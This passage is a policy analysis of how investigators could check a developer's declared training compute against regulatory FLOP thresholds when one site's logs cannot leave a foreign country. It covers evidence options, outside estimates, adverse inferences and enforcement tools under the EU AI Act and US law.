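An honest interim finding would give the full range and identify Site C as the reason it is so wide. The midpoint, 1.03 × 10^26, is just over the threshold, but it is a poor estimate because the affiliate probably used the chips either mostly for this model or mostly for something else.

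The developer declared 8 × 10^25, which is more than Sites A and B could have supplied at 45% utilization. Either Site B ran at about 51%, which would be very good for a large run, or the developer counted some work done elsewhere. The investigator should ask for a breakdown by site. If it includes Site C, someone at headquarters has already received figures from there, and the claim that nothing may leave the country becomes harder to believe.

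Under the EU's AI Act, Site A alone would settle this case, because its compute is five times the 10^25 threshold on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. Dividing every figure by ten gives a version closer to the EU threshold, with 1,000 chips at Site B and 1,200 at Site C. The European Commission (2025) guidelines let developers estimate compute from their hardware, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that they accept a 30% margin of error. In this version, a developer could honestly declare 8 × 10^24 when the true figure was as high as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

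### Which record would settle it

Four kinds of record from Site C might become available. They differ a great deal in how much they would settle.

| Record from Site C | Model is below 10^26 if | Model is above 10^26 if | Still open if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | It is far smaller than the lease implies | Never, on its own | It matches the lease |
| Power readings | The load stayed near zero | Never, on its own | The load was heavy |
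| Scheduler log | This model's jobs used under 6.5 million chip-hours | They used over 13.4 million | They used an amount in between |
| Training log | It shows under 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | It shows over 3.3 × 10^25 | It shows an amount in between |

The training log is the record to request, because its token count gives the FLOP (at six operations per parameter per token) without assuming a utilization rate. For a model with a trillion parameters, fewer than 4 trillion tokens at Site C would put the total below the threshold, and more than 5.4 trillion would put it above. Only a count between those numbers would leave the case open, and the lost log from Site B would then matter.

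A scheduler log leaves much more uncertainty about the compute used, because the investigator still has to guess the utilization, but it is a good check on the training log. A developer that removed half the rows from its training log would have to explain why the scheduler recorded twice as many hours as the training log shows.

Neither log helps if the developer labelled the jobs at Site C as a different project. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses both declared and undeclared training runs. An undeclared run is harder to check because there is no claim to test. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record every workload in one database, with its chip-hours, chip type, user, purpose and model. An auditor could then see what Site C was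 running, even if the work was unrelated to the model in dispute. Dean and Larsen don't consider the basic version robust enough against cheating, but argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6%. They designed the scheme to show how a company divides its compute between activities, so the 6% figure does not directly apply to the total for one model.

### Estimates made from outside

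If no record leaves Site C, the investigator can try to estimate its work from satellite images, power use and chip sales. A recent study of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a careful example of the method.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, identified the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove. This gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for the chips and other computing equipment in four buildings. To infer which chips filled the racks, they used estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips were installed four months after sale. They estimated that the three buildings in operation held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s (90% confidence interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

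The high end of that interval is almost four times the low end. At 35% utilization, the site would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 41 days under the central estimate, 92 under the low one and 23 under the high one. Some of the inputs are also less direct evidence than the images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the research group's directory entry for the site, assumes that about 76% of the racks are occupied, a rate reported for the whole Horinger New Area and not for Huawei's buildings.

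Cottier and Bye wanted to estimate how much computing capacity China has, for which a factor of four is tolerable, but a compute investigator needs to know what the chips did. The evidence that the buildings were running consisted of water vapor above a cooling tower, colored blurs that indicated turning fans, and cars parked outside. A turning fan shows only that something was producing heat when the image was taken. The chips could have been training the model in dispute, training another one, or answering users' questions. Epoch AI's published timeline also has no entry between June 11, 2025 and March 5, 2026, a gap long enough for four 60-day runs.

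Estimates of chip stocks have the same limitation on a larger scale. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures China's stock in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by peak speed, and warns that the US government cannot know how China uses its compute without better information. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives totals for five large developers that combine research, training and inference. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so an analyst who counted only the chips in their own buildings would miss most of that hardware.

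Outsiders also estimate the compute used to train individual models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, said that public estimates for Anthropic's models had typically been too high. He added that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification that the FLOP figure includes the reinforcement learning done after the main training stage.

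Anthropic had made a similar correction earlier. Willison (2025) quotes a note by the writer Ethan Mollick, whom the company contacted after he published a piece about its Sonnet 3.7 model. Anthropic told him that the model would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

The error probably arose because much of the models' capability came from better algorithms rather than more compute. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a similar explanation from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who also believes that the company trains more efficiently than its rivals. Anyone who infers training compute from a model's capability will overestimate how much an efficient developer used.

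Anthropic's figures are self-reported, like the figures a compute investigator has to check, and a company may want to look efficient. But McCandlish also said that since June the company has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10^25, which would cover more of its own models. This makes it less likely that the company understated its compute to avoid regulation. If he is right about algorithms, more of the strongest models will fall just under 10^26, and more disputes will depend on how much compute one site contributed.

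An investigator can still use an outside estimate to set an upper limit on compute. Including its share of the server's power, a B200 draws up to about 1.8 kilowatts, so the 12,000 chips at Site C would need roughly 22 megawatts of cooling. If satellite images showed cooling equipment for only 5 megawatts, about a quarter of the chips could have run at once. Site C would then have added at most about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and the highest possible total would fall to 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would clear the developer. Images of ample cooling would not be enough for a finding against it, because they would show only that the chips could have run, but they would give the investigator a reason to ask for more evidence.

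### What subsidy investigators do about missing files

Trade investigators have long had to make findings without evidence held by foreign parties, and EU law sets out a method for doing so. If a party withholds necessary information, the anti-subsidy regulation lets the Commission rely on the "facts available", meaning the best information it can find elsewhere. Under the regulation, a party that doesn't cooperate may get a worse result than if it had cooperated. An adverse inference goes further by treating the refusal itself as a sign that the missing record would have hurt the party.

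In the 2011 case on Chinese coated paper, the European Commission believed that state-owned banks were lending to paper makers too cheaply, but it did not get the files showing how the banks judged borrowers' risk. So it took the standard lending rate of China's central bank, assumed that every borrower deserved the best credit rating below investment grade, and added the premium that bond investors charge such companies. It counted the difference between the resulting rate and the rate the paper makers paid as a subsidy. The paper makers had to pay the higher duty even though the missing files belonged to the banks. They sued, and the EU's General Court dismissed their case in 2014.

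World Trade Organization rules limit the method. In a 2014 dispute about Indian steel, the organization's Appellate Body held that the substitute facts must reasonably replace the missing ones, and that investigators may not choose them to punish a party for refusing.

Part of this applies to Site C. A missing utilization figure is much like a missing interest rate, because the investigator knows that the chips existed and can fill in a typical value from comparable runs. At 35% utilization, Site B comes to 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP and a fully used Site C to 4.9 × 10^25, bringing the total to 1.2 × 10^26.

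But the total passes the threshold only if we assume that the chips at Site C worked on this model, and the paper case doesn't help establish that. Everyone in that case agreed that the banks had lent money to the paper makers, and the dispute was about the price of the loans. The compute investigator would have to assume that the chips were used for this model at all. No published bond yield or market average can show which model a cluster trained, so the substitute fact would be an adverse inference.

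### Whether an AI law allows the same

None of the four compute laws has a "facts available" clause. Article 91 of the AI Act attaches no factual conclusion to a company's silence, and the July 2026 regulation on procedure doesn't add one. The regulation does let the European Commission treat a document as containing no business secrets if the company fails to explain which parts are secret. The Commission may also ignore a late reply to its preliminary findings.

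The AI Act has no "facts available" power, and the omission looks deliberate, or at least hard for a court to repair. EU lawmakers had included one in the Foreign Subsidies Regulation of 2022, the law behind the Nuctech and JD.com cases, two years before they passed the AI Act. If a company doesn't supply the information needed to tell whether it benefited from public money, the Commission can treat it as having benefited.

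The Commission could still treat a refusal as one clue among several. In competition cases it can prove an infringement from a collection of circumstantial evidence, though any real doubt must count in the company's favor. In the European version of the three-site case, the other clues would be a lease, a bill and a declared figure that isn't entirely plausible. These would justify suspicion, but probably not a fine for a false declaration.

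The Commission can designate the model without proving that its training used 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it can do this on its own initiative, after an alert from its scientific panel, or when it learns of a risky model that the developer failed to notify. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu. These include the number of parameters, benchmark results and the model's impact on the market, which the Commission presumes to be high if the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Compute is also a criterion, but the Commission may infer it from the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training.

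So outside estimates have a legal role in designation that they don't have in a finding about the threshold. But they have often been too high, at least for Anthropic, so the Commission would do well to base a designation mainly on what the model can do, which it can test in Brussels without anything from Site C.

In the United States, the general rules of civil procedure can provide a power that the AI laws leave out. If a company disobeys a federal court's order to produce records, the judge may treat the disputed facts as established. California's courts have a similar power. The state's Attorney General could sue and obtain an order for the training log from Site C. If the developer refused to produce the log, the Attorney General could ask the judge to accept that the chips trained this model. Before making the order, the court would need jurisdiction over the developer and would weigh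 the foreign ban.

The rule is stricter when electronic records have been lost. A federal judge may presume that the lost records were unfavorable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them. If the operator deleted Site B's readings under its normal 15-day schedule, the investigator could not use that rule against the developer.

### When sending the record would be a crime

A developer will object that it is unfair to draw conclusions from its silence when the law requires it to stay silent. The objection is also about logic, as some simple arithmetic shows.

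Suppose the investigator thinks the model is equally likely to be over or under the threshold. If nothing prevents disclosure, perhaps 90% of developers over the threshold would refuse to hand over the log, and only 10% of those under it would. A refusal then raises the probability that the model is over from 50% to 90%. But if sending the log could put an engineer in prison, nearly every developer would refuse, whether over or under the threshold, and the probability would stay at about 50%. The investigator can therefore treat a refusal as evidence that the model is over the threshold only if a developer under it would probably have handed over the log.

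The best reply is to look at what else the developer could lawfully have done. It could have applied for permission, sent hashes of the log if the ban allowed that, given a breakdown of its declared total, or proposed that an expert read the file on site. An innocent developer has good reason to try these steps because each might clear it, while a guilty one has reason to avoid them. If the developer tried everything open to it and the host government still refused, the investigator should infer nothing from its silence. If it only sent a two-line letter citing the blocking law, its silence is some evidence of guilt.

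The US Supreme Court took roughly this position in the 1958 case about the Swiss holding company. The company avoided losing the whole case because it had acted in good faith, but the court added that the trial judge might be justified in drawing unfavorable inferences about particular events if the files stayed secret.

The investigator can also argue that if a ban always prevented a conclusion, a government could pass one to help its developers, who could then report whatever figure suited them. The developer also chose to train at Site C. That point is fair if the ban existed when the affiliate signed the lease, but much weaker if a ministry announced the ban after the run. In the Nuctech case, the archived mailboxes were older than the Chinese order protecting them.

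Who holds the record also matters. The developer's own affiliate holds Site C's logs, so the group is answerable for its own conduct. If an unrelated operator held them, the developer would, like the paper makers, bear the consequences of someone else's refusal. EU courts accepted that result for import duties, but it would be harder to defend for a fine, which requires intention or negligence on the developer's part.

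### Fines, withdrawal and designation

The Commission has several ways to respond to a refusal, and they require it to prove different things. In the European version of the case, they compare like this:

| Response | What the Commission must show | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for refusing | A valid request that the developer intentionally or negligently failed to answer | Punishes the refusal, but the total stays unknown |
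| Fine for ignoring systemic-risk duties | That the duties applied, through compute, capabilities or designation | Punishes the breach, but may depend on Site C |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | Limits or ends EU sales, whatever the total was |
| Designation | Capabilities or impact equal to those of the most advanced models | Imposes the safety duties from then on |

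Both fines have the same maximum, which the European Commission's *Article 101* page gives as 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The page lists failure to answer an Article 91 request among the grounds for a fine. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for refusals, but Article 101 contains no such limit. The figure resembles the maximum in Article 99 for giving national authorities and certification bodies misleading information about AI systems. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the mistake would put the maximum at €100 million instead of €300 million.

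Article 101 bases the maximum fine on the turnover of the "provider", but it is unclear whether that includes the rest of the provider's group. If a group could establish that a small affiliate is the provider, the maximum might fall to €15 million, which applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission would argue that the whole group's turnover counts, as it does in competition law.

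The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow with each day of refusal, but only in a sentence about how to set the amount. It does not clearly give the Commission power to impose them. A developer that keeps refusing may therefore face a single fine, whereas the Chinese banks in the Washington case faced $50,000 a day. The Commission could send a new request and fine a second refusal, but it would first have to issue new preliminary findings and give the developer at least 21 days to respond.

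Withdrawal is the most severe response and the hardest to justify. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer that doesn't comply. The measure has to be proportionate, and one missing log would be a weak reason to withdraw a product that thousands of companies use unless the Commission also had evidence that the model was dangerous. If the developer had published the weights, withdrawal would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded.

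The procedural regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market before the Commission opens formal proceedings. These measures require a risk of serious damage and a provisional finding of infringement, so a doubtful compute figure would not be enough. A developer could also argue that the Commission gave itself this power without a basis in the Act, which authorized it only to write procedural rules.

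Designation fits the problem best. A designated developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, the same duties it would have had if Site C's log had shown a total above the threshold. It doesn't have to send anything abroad, so nobody breaks the host country's law. But a designation doesn't establish whether the original figure was false, so it can't support a fine for lying.

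A wrong designation is also slow to undo. The developer must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must offer new reasons that have arisen since the decision. A log that existed before the decision may not qualify. The developer could reply that the host government's permission to release it is new. The European Commission would be unwise to reject that argument, because doing so would remove the developer's main reason to seek permission.

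### When refusing pays

A developer that thinks only about money will refuse to hand over a log if the penalty for refusing is less than the losses it would face from what the log reveals. Under the current AI Act, that is often true for a developer with something to hide. If it hands over Site C's log, the Commission can prove that it failed to meet its systemic-risk duties and fine it up to 3% of turnover. If it refuses, it risks a fine with the same maximum, but its compute figure stays unproved and the duties may never apply. Refusing also gains it time, because developers often replace a model within a year, and safety duties are of little use once nobody runs the model.

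The laws with a threshold of 10^26 are weaker still. California's SB 53 has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and South Korea's is 30 million won, or about $20,000. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting the chips at Site C for 60 days cost about $52 million. California's maximum penalty for one violation is about 2% of that. An American court's contempt fines could add up to much more, but only after the Attorney General won an order.

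Refusing is a bad choice for an honest developer that could lawfully disclose, because it would risk a fine to hide a log that clears it. Refusing is also risky for a company that has a large European business or needs something else from the regulator, as JD.com did. The Commission's fine may have little effect on a developer with few European customers and no assets in the EU, because a court in Beijing is unlikely to enforce it.

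Raising the fines would not solve this for developers that can leave, and would hit companies facing a genuine ban hardest. A legislature could instead remove the benefit of refusing by presuming that any chips the developer's own group leased during the training period worked on the model, at a typical utilization, until the developer showed otherwise. The presumption would trigger the safety duties but no fine. In the three-site case, the total would then be 1.2 × 10^26 and the developer would have to comply.

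Such a rule would sometimes give the wrong result. If the affiliate had really used Site C to rank videos, the developer would have to carry out risk assessments that lawmakers never meant to require. The developer could end this obligation by letting an approved expert count the tokens at Site C, or by showing power readings too low for the chips to have been busy. The host government would have a reason to allow this, since refusing would prolong the burden on the company its own law was supposed to protect.
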